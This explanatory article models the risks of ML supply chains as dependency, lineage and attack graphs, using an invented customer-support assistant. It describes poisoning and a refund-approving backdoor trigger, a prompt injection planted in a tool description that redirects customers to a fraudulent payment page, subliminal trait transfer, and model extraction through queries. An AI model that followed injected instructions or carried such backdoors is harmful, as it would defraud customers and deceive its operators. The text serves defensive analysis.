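# Dependency graphs of machine learning systems: datasets, pretrained models and libraries as sources of risk

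## The parts of a machine learning system and the example used here

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes partly from code that programmers write, such as the code that receives a request and displays a reply, and partly from training on examples. Most organisations build these systems partly from datasets, models and code that they download from others, and a flaw or a deliberate change in any of these can reach the finished product. A dependency graph records which components rely on which, so that engineers can trace how far a problem in one component may spread.

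Sharing components saves a lot of work. Lohn (2021) writes in *Poison in the Well*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that in 2016 Google's engineers found they could cut the code of Google Translate from 500,000 lines to 500 by moving to neural networks. The new code could be this short because it links to datasets, trained models and a library, TensorFlow, that alone had 2.5 million lines.

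### Datasets, training and weights

A dataset is a collection of examples. ImageNet, for years the dominant dataset for image recognition, contains more than 14 million pictures that people sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. The datasets used to train language models contain text.

Training turns examples into a model. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, write a model as a function h_θ(x), where x is the input and θ (theta) stands for the numbers that fix what the function does. In a neural network, the kind of model behind today's language systems, most of these numbers are weights: the strengths of the connections between the network's small processing units. A training program takes an example, computes the model's output, measures the gap between that output and the wanted one, adjusts the weights slightly so that the gap shrinks, and goes on to the next example.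 The gap is the loss. The aim is a set of weights that makes the average loss over all n examples small:

average loss = (1/n) × (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n)

Each example is one term in that sum, so a person who alters or adds examples can, without access to the training program, change the weights that training produces.

Nobody can identify such a change by inspecting the weights afterwards. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) explains that an ordinary program keeps a sensitive value at a particular place in memory, whereas a network's knowledge is spread across its weighted connections. A model file contains long tables of numbers, with nothing to show which record in the dataset affected which numbers.

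The program saves the weights to disk during and after training. The saved file, or set of files, is called a checkpoint. A team can resume an interrupted run from it, give it to another team or publish it.

Inference is the use of a trained model to compute an output from an input. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, so a conversation with a chatbot does not by itself change the model. The conversation can change the model later if the operator adds it to a training set.

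### Reusing other people's models

Most companies cannot train a large model from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. So these companies start with a pretrained model, which someone else has already trained. Some developers sell access to their models over the internet but don't release the weights. Others offer the weights for download, which makes a model "open-weight". According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) were open-weight in 2025.

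People find and download such models on a model hub, a public site that stores models and datasets under their makers' accounts. The largest is Hugging Face, where *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models. About two thirds of them had a model card, a document in which the maker can describe the model's purpose and what went into it. Uploaders can also tag a model, and one kind of tag names the base model they derived it from.

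Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The training procedure is the same, except that the weights start from the downloaded values. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a checkpoint about as large as the original.

Engineers can reduce the computing and storage needed by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that work alongside the downloaded ones, which stay unchanged. In a common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, stays fixed. Training fills two smaller tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and the software adds their product to the large one. This leaves 65,536 numbers to train and store. The adapter file is of little use without the base model it was trained for.

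A language model computes with numbers, so a tokenizer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number from a fixed vocabulary. It also turns the model's output back into text. Configuration files record settings such as the number of layers in the network. Tokenizer and configuration files are small and easy to overlook, but if someone swapped the vocabulary numbers for "refund" and "repair", the model would process a request for a refund as a request for a repair, even though its weights had not changed.

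### Libraries and packages

A library is code that programmers write once so that others can call it from their own programs. In Python, the usual language of machine learning, people distribute libraries as packages. A package has a name, a version number and a list of the other packages it needs.

A package manager is a program that installs packages. When an engineer types one command, the manager downloads the requested package from a public index such as PyPI, reads that package's list of the other packages it needs, and downloads those too, repeating the process until nothing is missing. In March 2021, TensorFlow had about four million monthly downloads from PyPI, according to Lohn. TensorFlow needs NumPy, a package for arithmetic on tables of numbers, so a program built on TensorFlow also relies on NumPy, even if the program's author doesn't know about it. NumPy is a transitive dependency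 of that program, meaning that the program relies on it only through another component.

### The support assistant

The example used here is an invented company whose support assistant answers customers' questions about orders and refunds. Its engineers downloaded a base model from a public hub. They used an open-source training library to fine-tune it on a public dataset of customer-service dialogues and on the company's own archive of support tickets. An open-source gateway package receives each customer's query, passes it to the fine-tuned model, sends back the answer and logs the conversation. From time to time, the engineers copy logged conversations into the ticket archive for the next round of fine-tuning.

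The assistant has eleven components.

| Component | What it is | Who makes it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Sample customer-service dialogues on a hub | An outside publisher, often from many people's contributions | The publisher, anyone who gets into the publisher's account, the hub's operator |
| Ticket archive | Past requests and replies, plus conversations from the log | Customers and support staff | Staff with write access to the storage; customers, through what they write |
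| Base model | A checkpoint of a pretrained language model | An outside developer | The developer, anyone who gets into the developer's account, the hub's operator |
| Tokenizer and configuration files | The vocabulary and settings that belong to the base model | Usually the same developer | The same people; company engineers, in their local copy |
| Training library | Open-source code that runs the fine-tuning | Volunteers and employees of various firms | Its maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept |
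| Package that the training library needs | Open-source code that the library calls | Other maintainers, whom the company may not know | Those maintainers and their contributors |
| Fine-tuned model | The checkpoint that answers customers | The company's engineers | Staff with access to the training run or the model storage |
| Gateway package | Open-source code that carries queries and answers | Outside maintainers | Its maintainers; company engineers, through its settings |
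| User query | The text that a customer types | The customer | The customer; whoever controls the gateway |
| Answer | The text that goes back to the customer | The fine-tuned model generates it | Whoever controls the gateway; indirectly, anyone who can change the model or the query |
| Conversation log | Stored queries and answers | The gateway package writes it | Staff with access to the storage; customers, through what they type |

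Outside suppliers make six of the eleven parts. The company's engineers did not choose one of those six, which the package manager installed along with the training library. The two columns about people also don't always match. The company owns its ticket archive, but Coalition for Secure AI warns that anyone with write access to data storage could manipulate training data, and that a compromised Python package could silently modify it. A package maintainer with no account at the company might therefore be able to alter records in the archive.

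A customer might do the same. What someone types into the assistant goes into the log, then the archive, and then the next model. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs return to it as inputs. Papernot and colleagues note that where a model keeps learning while in use, an attacker can alter it slowly with crafted inputs, and that such attacks are common against spam filters. The company retrains in rounds, which slows such an attack but doesn't prevent it.

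### Attackers and what they are after

An attacker is anyone who deliberately tries to make a system do what its owner does not want. The attacker may be a stranger, a paying customer, a volunteer on a library project or an employee. Security specialists usually classify the damage by the security property it destroys.

Confidentiality means that only the people entitled to some information can read it. A customer would breach it by coaxing the assistant into repeating another customer's address from the ticket archive. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, calls such a loss a "privacy compromise" and applies the term to stolen weights as well as leaked data. Integrity means that components and outputs are free of unauthorised change. An attacker breaches it by getting the assistant to send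 customers to a fraudster's payment page. Availability means that users get the service when they need it. An attacker can disrupt it with a flood of queries that leaves customers waiting.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. In ordinary software it is often a programming mistake, which the maintainers can correct in a new version. *SoK* and its successors deal with vulnerabilities that are harder to repair. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) counts it as a vulnerability that people can systematically manipulate a model's input, though the code may contain no mistake to correct.

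Poisoning means placing data in a training set so that the trained model misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include direct tampering with a model's parameters. A backdoor is hidden behaviour of a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose the assistant handles refunds correctly unless a query contains a certain string of letters, in which case it always approves the refund. The attacker picks a string that ordinary customers never type, so the company's tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by changing the weights in a checkpoint. Poisoned data can also do harm without a trigger, for instance by making the model worse at everything.

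### One tampered dataset

In September the hub's operator warns that the public dataset contained tampered records from 3 March to 12 April. The company finds the dataset on its list of components, so it knows it may have a problem. The support manager will next want to know which answers are affected, but the list doesn't show that.

To work that out, the engineers have to trace everything that relies on the dataset and when each part used it. They downloaded a copy on 5 March and used it to train the second version of the fine-tuned model, which went into service on 20 March. Earlier answers came from the first version, which was trained on an older copy, so this tampering cannot have affected them. Answers from 20 March onwards are suspect. In June the engineers trained a third version on a fresh, clean copy of the dataset. Its answers are suspect too, because the ticket archive by then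 held nearly three months of conversations with the second version, which could pass the effects of the tampering on to the third.

This reasoning can show only that models and conversations are suspect. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) point out in *Threat Modeling for AI* that an attacker who can make arbitrary changes to a training dataset gains only the weaker ability to influence the resulting model. A few false records among many thousands may have no visible effect. The engineers can use the links to find which models and conversations to examine, but they must examine them to learn whether any answer was wrong.

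Tampered records may also have entered through the base model, a route that the company cannot trace itself. For the third version, its engineers had moved to a newer release of that model, which the developer trained that spring. If the developer's training data included the same public dataset, tampered records may have affected the downloaded weights. The company's own files would not show this, and the hub might not either. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets. The engineers would probably have to ask the developer, who might not reply.

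## What the nodes and edges stand for

To trace the tampered dataset, the company's engineers had to ask of each component what relied on it. A dependency graph stores the answers.

A graph is a pair G = (V, E), where V is a set of nodes and E is a set of edges, each joining two nodes. In a directed graph, each edge has a direction, so (u, v) and (v, u) are different edges. For the support assistant, V contains the eleven components, and the edge (public dataset, fine-tuned model) means that the model relies on the dataset.

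*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) draws each edge as an arrow from a parent to its child. If a chain of arrows leads from u to v, u is an ancestor of v and v is a descendant of u. The downstream reach of a compromise consists of the compromised node's descendants and the people who use them. A program can find the descendants by following every arrow from the compromised node, and from each node it reaches, until it finds no new nodes.

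The arrows in the graphs below run from upstream to downstream, which is also the direction in which risk flows. Many published graphs use the opposite direction. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025), for example, draws arrows from each package to the packages it needs. Following those arrows from a compromised package leads to its dependencies and misses all the packages that depend on it.

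### Published definitions

Researchers agree more on the notation than on what should count as a node. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) represents the supply chain as S = (C, D), where C is a set of components and D is a set of dependencies. The components are computing resources, tools, datasets, models and applications. The paper lists nine kinds of dependency, such as dataset to model, model to model and tool to application. The formula allows an edge between any two components, but the list has no edge from a model or an application to a dataset. It therefore leaves out datasets generated by models and the support assistant's conversations that are added to its own training data.

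Hopkins and colleagues restrict their nodes to models and datasets, so their graph would leave out the support assistant's training library and gateway package. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses organisations as nodes. That suits questions about market power, but a single node for the company would cover the whole support assistant, and the graph would not separate one version of the assistant's model from another.

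*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) uses two graphs. In the main graph, which covers a stack of 48 open-source projects, the nodes are software projects and an edge means that one project uses another. In the lineage graph, the nodes are artifacts, which are any lasting objects that the software produces or consumes, such as datasets or checkpoints. The edges are transformations, such as fine-tuning, that make one artifact out of others.

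### The assistant drawn twice

A package dependency graph shows which packages need which others. Only three of the assistant's eleven components are packages:

```
package that the training library needs ──→ training library

gateway package
```

The gateway package stands alone because the example names no package that it needs. The other eight components belong in the lineage graph:

```
public dataset ─────────────────────┐
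ticket archive ─────────────────────┤
base model ─────────────────────────┼──→ fine-tuned model
tokenizer and configuration files ──┘

fine-tuned model ──┐
user query ────────┴──→ answer

user query ──┐
answer ──────┴──→ conversation log ──→ ticket archive
```

The fine-tuned model has four parents here, whereas *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines lineage as a tree in which every fine-tuned model has exactly one parent, the model whose weights it started from. That tree has no nodes for datasets, so the hub's warning about the public dataset could not be attached to anything. The tree also cannot represent a merged model, which combines the weights of several models. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, counted 14,455 merged models in a Hugging Face lineage graph of 685,139 models.

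The graph may also be missing an arrow from the public dataset to the base model, since the company doesn't know what the base model's developer trained on. With that arrow, the dataset would reach the assistant by two routes. Hopkins and colleagues call such links between a component's ancestors "hidden interactions".

The two drawings share no nodes, but a dependency graph has to join them because a malicious training library could alter the weights of the fine-tuned model, and the gateway can alter every answer. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) connects 12,180 code repositories with 3,988 language models and 708 datasets in such a graph.

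Engineers can also make the training run a node. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) cites a similar definition of provenance from the web standards body W3C, in which the nodes include data, the activities that transform data, and the people or organisations involved. With a node for "fine-tuning run, March", the datasets, the base model and the training library all point to the run, and the run points to the model it produces. The graph then also shows which inputs were used together.

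### Attack graphs and bills of materials

People often confuse these two graphs with attack graphs. In an attack graph, the nodes are conditions that an attacker must meet, such as "controls the publisher's account" or "the company trains on the changed copy", and the last node is a harm. An analyst uses the dependency graph to work out which conditions can follow from which. One dependency may lead to several attack steps, or to none if nobody outside the company can reach the component.

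*TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, describes a software bill of materials (SBOM) as a detailed inventory of components with their origins, dependencies and known vulnerabilities. An AIBOM adds datasets, weights and model settings. Because these inventories can list dependencies, they may contain part of a dependency graph. The paper objects that CycloneDX, a widely used format, can store a dependency graph but has no link to show that particular training code produced particular weights. It promotes its own format, which includes such a link.

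| Record | Nodes or entries | Meaning of a link | What the company can look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package dependency graph | Software packages | One package needs another | Whether a flawed package is installed, and what brought it in |
| Lineage graph | Datasets, models and other artifacts | Someone made one artifact from another | Which models a tampered dataset may have affected |
| Attack graph | Conditions an attacker must meet | One condition helps to bring about the next | How a stranger could get false refunds approved |
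| Bill of materials | All listed components | Often none; sometimes a dependency | Whether a component is present, and in which version |

### Symbolic and trained artifacts

Cesarano and Monperrus divide artifacts by whether an engineer can work out their behaviour by reading them. Symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts, prompt templates and server settings, contain explicit instructions. Trained artifacts, such as checkpoints and adapters, hold learned numbers. An engineer who compares two versions of the gateway's settings line by line can see that the new one sends refund requests to a different address. Comparing two releases of the base model the same way produces only a very long list of changed numbers.

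The company also cannot recover a lost record by training the model again. Many programs can be rebuilt from their source code into an identical file, but two training runs with the same inputs produce different weights, partly because the order of the chips' rounded calculations varies. If nobody recorded which copy of the dataset went into the second version of the fine-tuned model, repeating the run won't reveal which one it was. The company therefore has to add the edges for trained artifacts to the graph when the training happens.

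Datasets fit neither category well. People can read them record by record, but that doesn't show what a model will learn from them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on these numbers also came to favour owls, although a reviewer would have found no mention of owls in the data.

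### Couplings that no manifest declares

A package's manifest lists the other packages it needs and often the versions it accepts, so a package manager can reject an incompatible combination. Cesarano and Monperrus describe three couplings in AI systems that no package manager enforces.

An adapter depends on the base model it was trained on. Suppose a company trained an adapter and then moved to a newer release of the base model. If the tables of weights were still the same size, the software could load the old adapter without an error and add corrections meant for different weights. This dependency is often partly declared, because many adapters come with a configuration file that names the base model. Wei and colleagues used that field to find missing parent models. But the name need not identify the exact release, and the corresponding field on Hugging Face's model pages is, according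 to *modelDNA* (2026), optional, unverified and frequently absent.

A search index depends on an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If the company let the assistant search its help pages, the index would hold the numbers for each page. The embedding model would convert a customer's question in the same way, and the software would return the pages with the closest numbers. If an engineer replaced the embedding model without rebuilding the index, the question's numbers would no longer be comparable with those stored for the pages. The search would still return pages, but not useful ones, and it would show no error message.

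Prompts depend on the form of a model's output. A prompt template might tell the assistant's model to end each reply with "REFUND: YES" or "REFUND: NO", and the gateway searches for those phrases. If a new version of the model writes "Refund approved" instead, the gateway finds neither phrase and the customer gets no refund.

In all three cases, the arrow runs from the first component to the second in these pairs: base model and adapter, embedding model and index, and language model and prompt template. Engineers fitted the second component to the first.

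### When to draw an edge

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses the narrowest rule in the literature, counting a model as derived from another only if it inherits the other's weights. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) searched public documents and code for the models and datasets behind four well-documented language models, and had an AI model check each link against its evidence. Of the 1,654 dependencies that passed, just 28 were inherited weights, the only kind the narrow rule counts. Another 813 were training inputs, and 350 were operations such as generating or filtering training data.

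For security, a better and broader test is whether a change in a node could change the system's behaviour or harm the machine that hosts it. The test includes the machine because a malicious package can do damage without changing the system's answers. Cesarano and Monperrus mention a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a gateway package, that stole cloud passwords and keys in early 2026.

The test is harder to apply to a teacher model that is never released. Suppose the base model's developer trained it to imitate a larger in-house model. The company downloads nothing from the teacher, but a different teacher would have given different answers to imitate, so the edge belongs in the graph. The influence may also extend beyond what the developer meant to copy. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with number sequences on small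 models. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. When teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97% of the students did so, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, which has a different architecture, 14% did so, and the median rise among them was 2.5 points. This second effect is weak, and a preference for an animal is a much simpler trait than a habit of approving false refunds, but the company still can't rule out a teacher's influence just because the two models are unrelated.

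A dataset written by another model adds one more step. DR Tulu, one of the four models that Adhikesaven and colleagues examined, was trained partly on data made with ScholarQA, a tool whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Claude is therefore upstream of DR Tulu. A model can also shape a dataset without writing any of it. The developers of SmolLM3 trained it on FineMath, a collection of web pages about mathematics. A classifier trained on ratings from a Llama model chose the pages, so those ratings affected which pages SmolLM3 was trained on.

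The finished dataset is a fixed file, which no later change to Claude or Llama can alter. A compromise of the generating model therefore makes the dataset suspect if it happened before the model wrote the data, but not if it happened afterwards. The edge needs a date so that engineers can tell which is the case.

A test set that the company uses only to approve releases can affect which version goes into service, even though it never changes the weights. Suppose the engineers release a new version only if it handles 95% of 500 test conversations correctly. An attacker who deletes the difficult refund cases from the test set could get a bad version approved, so the edge runs from the test set to the version in service. Adhikesaven and colleagues call such links indirect dependencies, and found 360 that came from evaluations and comparison experiments. Cesarano and Monperrus also make the pass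 mark a node, since lowering it can change which checkpoint ships. However, a score alone does not justify an edge. *ArtifactLinker* (2026) describes a graph built mainly from records of models' scores on datasets, and many such scores may not have influenced any release.

With a remote model API, the company sends each query to a model on the supplier's computers. The company has no model file to inventory, and the package graph shows at most the small package that makes the connection. But the dependency is stronger than in the other cases, because the supplier can replace the model at any time. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, while customers could not return to the earlier version.

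These links differ in how soon a change upstream can have an effect:

| Type of edge | Example | When a change can reach the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies code | Needed package → training library | When the company installs the new version |
| Supplies training data or starting weights | Public dataset → fine-tuned model | At the next training run with the new copy |
| Carries out the training | Training library → fine-tuned model | At the next training run |
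| Writes or selects data | Another model → public dataset | When the company trains on a new edition of the dataset |
| Fits only one partner | Embedding model → search index | As soon as someone replaces one without the other |
| Decides a release | Test set → version in service | At the next release decision |
| Answers over the internet | Remote model → answer | At the next query |

One objection to this test is that it makes everything a dependency. A new graphics driver can change how calculations are rounded in both training and use, so the driver would be upstream of every answer. So would the chips, the power supply and the research paper from which an engineer took a training setting.

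An item should be in the graph only if a change to it would reach the system through a step that the company or a supplier already performs, such as a download, a training run, a release test or a query. A paper that the engineers read last year can be left out, because altering it changes nothing until one of them rereads it and decides to act on it. Adhikesaven and colleagues also leave out general citations and vague inspiration, but they keep 103 links to recipes that developers explicitly adopted. Their audit also covers licences and contaminated tests, where a borrowed recipe may matter more than it does to an attacker.

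The driver and the power supply are real dependencies, and the sceptic is right that the test gives no reason to leave them out. The company can still stop at a boundary for practical reasons, such as drawing its cloud provider as a single node, as long as it records that it hasn't looked further. It can also follow only some types of edge at a time. To trace a tampered dataset, the engineers need the edges for training data and can ignore electricity. The presence of an edge doesn't show how likely each change is or how much harm it would do.

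### Loops and versions

The lineage drawing contains the assistant's feedback loop, from the fine-tuned model through the log and the ticket archive to the next fine-tuned model. Hopkins and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which a language model's articles end up on the web and then in its successor's training data. Cen and colleagues point out that upstream and downstream have no clear meaning in a loop. Each component is its own ancestor, so tampering with one seems to affect all the others, including conversations that took place earlier.

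The loop appears because one node stands for something that changed over time. The archive that went into the second version of the model did not contain conversations with the second version. With a separate node for each version, the company's history becomes a line:

```
public dataset, copy of 5 March ──→ model, version 2 ──→ log from 20 March to June
    ──→ ticket archive, June ──→ model, version 3
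```

A search downstream from the tampered copy no longer reaches the first version of the model.

A dependency graph has no loops if its nodes are versions and an edge can run from u to v only if u was complete before v. Let t(v) be the time at which version v was complete, so every edge from u to v has t(u) < t(v). A loop through versions u, v and w would then require t(u) < t(v) < t(w) < t(u), which is impossible. The same holds for longer loops.

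The argument works only if nobody changes a version after something has used it. Monthly versions may not be enough. If the engineers trained the third version of the model on 10 June and added its first conversations to the archive on 20 June, a single node for "archive, June" would be both upstream and downstream of that model. They need to close one version of the archive when the training run reads it and start another for later additions.

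File system designers had this problem with programs that read and write the same files. *Causality-Based Versioning* (Muniswamy-Reddy and Holland) describes a system that prevents loops by declaring the current version of a file finished and starting a new one. Doing this at every write uses a lot of resources, so a more efficient method in the paper does it only when the file acquires a new ancestor. For the ticket archive, a batch of conversations with a new version of the model would be a new ancestor.

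Successive versions may also need edges between them. The June archive still contains the tickets from March, including anything wrong with them. *vCause* (2026) uses a graph of computer events that has such edges between versions alongside the ordinary dependencies. But the clean copy of the public dataset needs no edge from the tampered one for this purpose, if the publisher did remove the bad records.

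Cen and colleagues suggest dated snapshots of the whole graph for studying change, but these don't have the same effect, because a snapshot for June may still contain the entire loop if the conversations, copying and training all happened that month.

Giving each version of a package its own node makes the graph much larger. For the Python packages they studied, Hu and colleagues' graph had 10,354 nodes with only the latest version of each package and 123,992 with all versions. The smaller graph is easier to read, but the company could not use it to find out whether the release it installed in March was one of the bad ones.

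## Three layers: user interaction, developer pipeline and outside suppliers

A customer and a maintainer of the gateway package can both affect the support assistant's answers, and the dependency graph has arrows for both. But the customer can only type messages, while the maintainer can release code that alters every answer. Engineers can show this difference by sorting the nodes into layers by who can write to them (change, add or delete something in them) and when.

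The user-facing layer contains what people outside the company can reach while the service runs. The developer pipeline contains what the company's own staff collect, train, test and deploy. The supply-chain layer contains what outside parties make, which they can change before the company first downloads a copy and before each update. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues similarly distinguished attackers who tamper with training from those who can reach only the finished model. They also distinguished read access to the training data from write access.

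| Layer | Components | Who writes to them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-facing layer | User query, answer, conversation log | Customers, and the software that responds to them | During every conversation |
| Developer pipeline | Ticket archive, fine-tuned model | The company's staff | When they copy records, train or deploy |
| Supply-chain layer | Public dataset, base model, tokenizer and configuration files, training library, package that the training library needs, gateway package | Publishers, developers, maintainers, the hub's operator | Before a download or an update |

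Customers add their words to the conversation log in every conversation without anyone's approval, but those words reach the ticket archive only when an engineer copies them. The gateway package runs on the company's computers, but outside maintainers write its code. One person may also have access to several layers, for example a customer who contributes to the public dataset.

Nine edges cross from one layer to another:

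| From | To | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain layer | Developer pipeline | Public dataset, base model, tokenizer and configuration files, and training library → fine-tuned model |
| Supply-chain layer | User-facing layer | Gateway package → user query, answer and conversation log |
| Developer pipeline | User-facing layer | Fine-tuned model → answer |
| User-facing layer | Developer pipeline | Conversation log → ticket archive |

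No arrow leads into the supply-chain layer, so nothing a customer types into this assistant can change the base model. If the training program has permission to write to the ticket archive, there is a tenth crossing, from the training library to the archive. Training only has to read datasets, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out, so the engineers can remove this crossing by giving the program read-only access.

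### Assets and capabilities

Engineers also need to know how much control an attacker gains through each edge. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues start from assets, which are valuable things that need protection, and distinguish eight types:

| Asset type | In the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The query and anything the software adds to it before the model reads it |
| Outputs | The answer |
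| Output details or explanations | A confidence score, if the company shows one |
| Dataset | The public dataset and the ticket archive |
| Model parameters | The weights, and the values the model computes on the way to an answer |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | The pass mark for a release |
| Validation or monitoring results | The list of test conversations that the model handled badly |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the number of layers in the network, or how far each example moves the weights |

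The test results need protection because an attacker can use a list of the model's failures to plan attacks. The eight assets do not include software, so for each package the engineers ask what a flaw in it would let an attacker do to those assets. Some libraries, for example, slightly alter training examples before use to add variety. An attacker who takes over such a library can change the examples at will and need not hide the changes, because companies rarely keep the altered copies.

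Of the three security properties, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide confidentiality and integrity into four capabilities each and leave availability whole, which makes nine. Some capabilities imply others:

| Capability | What the attacker can do | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part of the asset | Everything except monitor |
| Make limited changes | Change only some parts, or only in certain ways | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect, influence, contribute |
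| Influence | Affect the asset through something related to it | Indirectly inspect |
| Contribute | Add data without being able to read the rest | Influence and indirectly inspect, for the attacker's own data only |
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it | Indirectly inspect |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from its effects | Nothing |
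| Monitor | See whether and how often something uses it | Nothing |
| Withhold | Keep others from using it | Nothing |

The researchers assume that anyone who can change a file can also read it, even though someone can overwrite a file without opening it. They chose cautious implications like this one so that engineers have to justify ruling a capability out. For attacks, they instead list the weakest capabilities that would be enough, and they have written a program that compares the two lists.

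An attacker's capability usually weakens as it spreads through a system. Controlling part of an asset gives an attacker a weaker capability over the whole, and controlling all of it gives a weaker capability over whatever relies on it. As with the tampered public dataset, an attacker who changes training data can only influence the model, because the training program computes the weights. Similarly, an attacker who can write any query can only influence the answer.

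Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe the typical case, and there are exceptions. If a filter reads the model's complete answer, an attacker who controls the answer controls the filter's entire input. An attacker can also turn a weak capability into a strong one, for instance by working out a model's architecture from how long it takes to run.

The rule also fits software poorly, because a package normally runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. Malicious code in the package that the training library needs can therefore do whatever the training library can do.

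### Three worked examples

The first example is a dataset D that combines D₁, from a source the attacker controls, with D₂, from a trusted source. Suppose D₁ is the public dataset of 10,000 dialogues and D₂ is the ticket archive of 40,000 records. Staff read the dialogues before training, so the attacker can make only limited changes to D₁, which must look harmless. The attacker has no capability over D₂ but can contribute to D as a whole. If nobody read the dialogues, the attacker could make arbitrary changes to D₁, which would amount to limited changes to D.

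If the attacker alters 100 dialogues, this changes 100 of the 50,000 terms in the average loss (0.2%). The other terms still pull the weights towards normal behaviour, so the attacker can only influence the model and, through it, the answers. That influence can still be dangerous, because the damage depends on what the 100 dialogues teach as well as on their number.

A tool is a function that a language model can call, such as one that looks up a parcel. The software places a description of each tool in the prompt, the full text that the model reads, so that the model can tell when to use it. Suppose the company adds a parcel-tracking tool from an outside firm, and an attacker gains control of its description. The attacker can change the description in any way, and so add text to the prompt, but cannot see what the customer typed. The description might contain an instruction to send every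 customer to a false payment page, and the model might follow it. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads.

The last example is the theft of a model through its ordinary interface. The attacker has full control over their own queries x and can inspect the answers h_θ(x), but cannot read the weights θ. They can collect many pairs of queries and answers and train their own model to give the same answers. This model may behave much like the original even if its weights are different. The researchers describe this as indirectly inspecting the model parameters. If the company displayed confidence scores, each query would reveal more about the model.

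### What the separation buys

The assistant's serving software only has to read the weights to answer customers, so a customer who can only send queries cannot change them. The base model's developer can change the weights before the company downloads them, and the training library's maintainers can change them during the company's fine-tuning, because a training program needs full write access to the weights.

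These attackers call for different defences. The company can limit how many queries a user sends and block a suspicious account, but a supplier's change stays in the model until someone replaces it.

The layers also let each team analyse its own part. The gateway team can list what an attacker could do to queries and answers without studying how the base model's developer works. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ask engineers to write down which capabilities an attacker may already have gained over each outside component, and to give their reasons. An entry for the base model might state that strangers could contribute to its training data, because the developer used public web pages. It might also state that only the developer's staff could change the finished weights, because nobody else can upload to the hub account. Good reasons include a record of the component's origin, the producer's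 reputation, and study by many outside researchers.

Another product that uses the same base model can reuse the entry, because the entry concerns how the developer made the model. Someone still has to check occasionally that the reasons hold. Reputation is a weak reason, since attackers can publish through a respected project's own channel, as they did with LiteLLM.

Separate teams can also miss flaws in how their components work together. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) used full access to examine deployed systems with millions of users. They found that vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined several models' outputs, and that making each model more accurate did not remove these vulnerabilities.

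Suppose the company adds a small model that screens queries. The screening team assumes that the assistant can cope with any strange query that gets through, while the assistant's team assumes that none will. Each team's analysis looks sound on its own, but their assumptions contradict each other. The company will notice only if someone compares the assumptions on both sides of every edge between teams.

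### Where the layers leak

When the engineers copy conversations into the ticket archive, every customer can contribute to the next model's training data. According to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, an attacker who wants to plant and use a backdoor needs only to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to later inputs. A customer of the support assistant can do both without breaking into any system.

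Cesarano and Monperrus describe other such routes, in which operators feed users' ratings and corrections back into training and testing, but they don't measure how common these are. The company can remove the edge by no longer copying conversations. If staff review the conversations instead, an attacker can still contribute text, but only if it looks harmless.

Outsiders can influence the assistant faster through the documents it retrieves. Suppose the company lets it search a public customer forum and adds the best-matching posts to the prompt. Anyone who posts there can then influence the answers other customers receive, without any retraining. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, treats such a "malicious content provider" as a separate class of attacker, alongside outside users, supply-chain attackers, insiders and people who have taken over a connected service.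 The forum's posters supply a component, as a dataset's publisher does, but the company never downloads and tests a fixed release. The forum belongs in the user-facing layer because outsiders write to it while the service runs, even though some of them may never have used the assistant.

Retrieval can also reveal too much. If the assistant searched the ticket archive without checking permissions, it might show one customer another's ticket.

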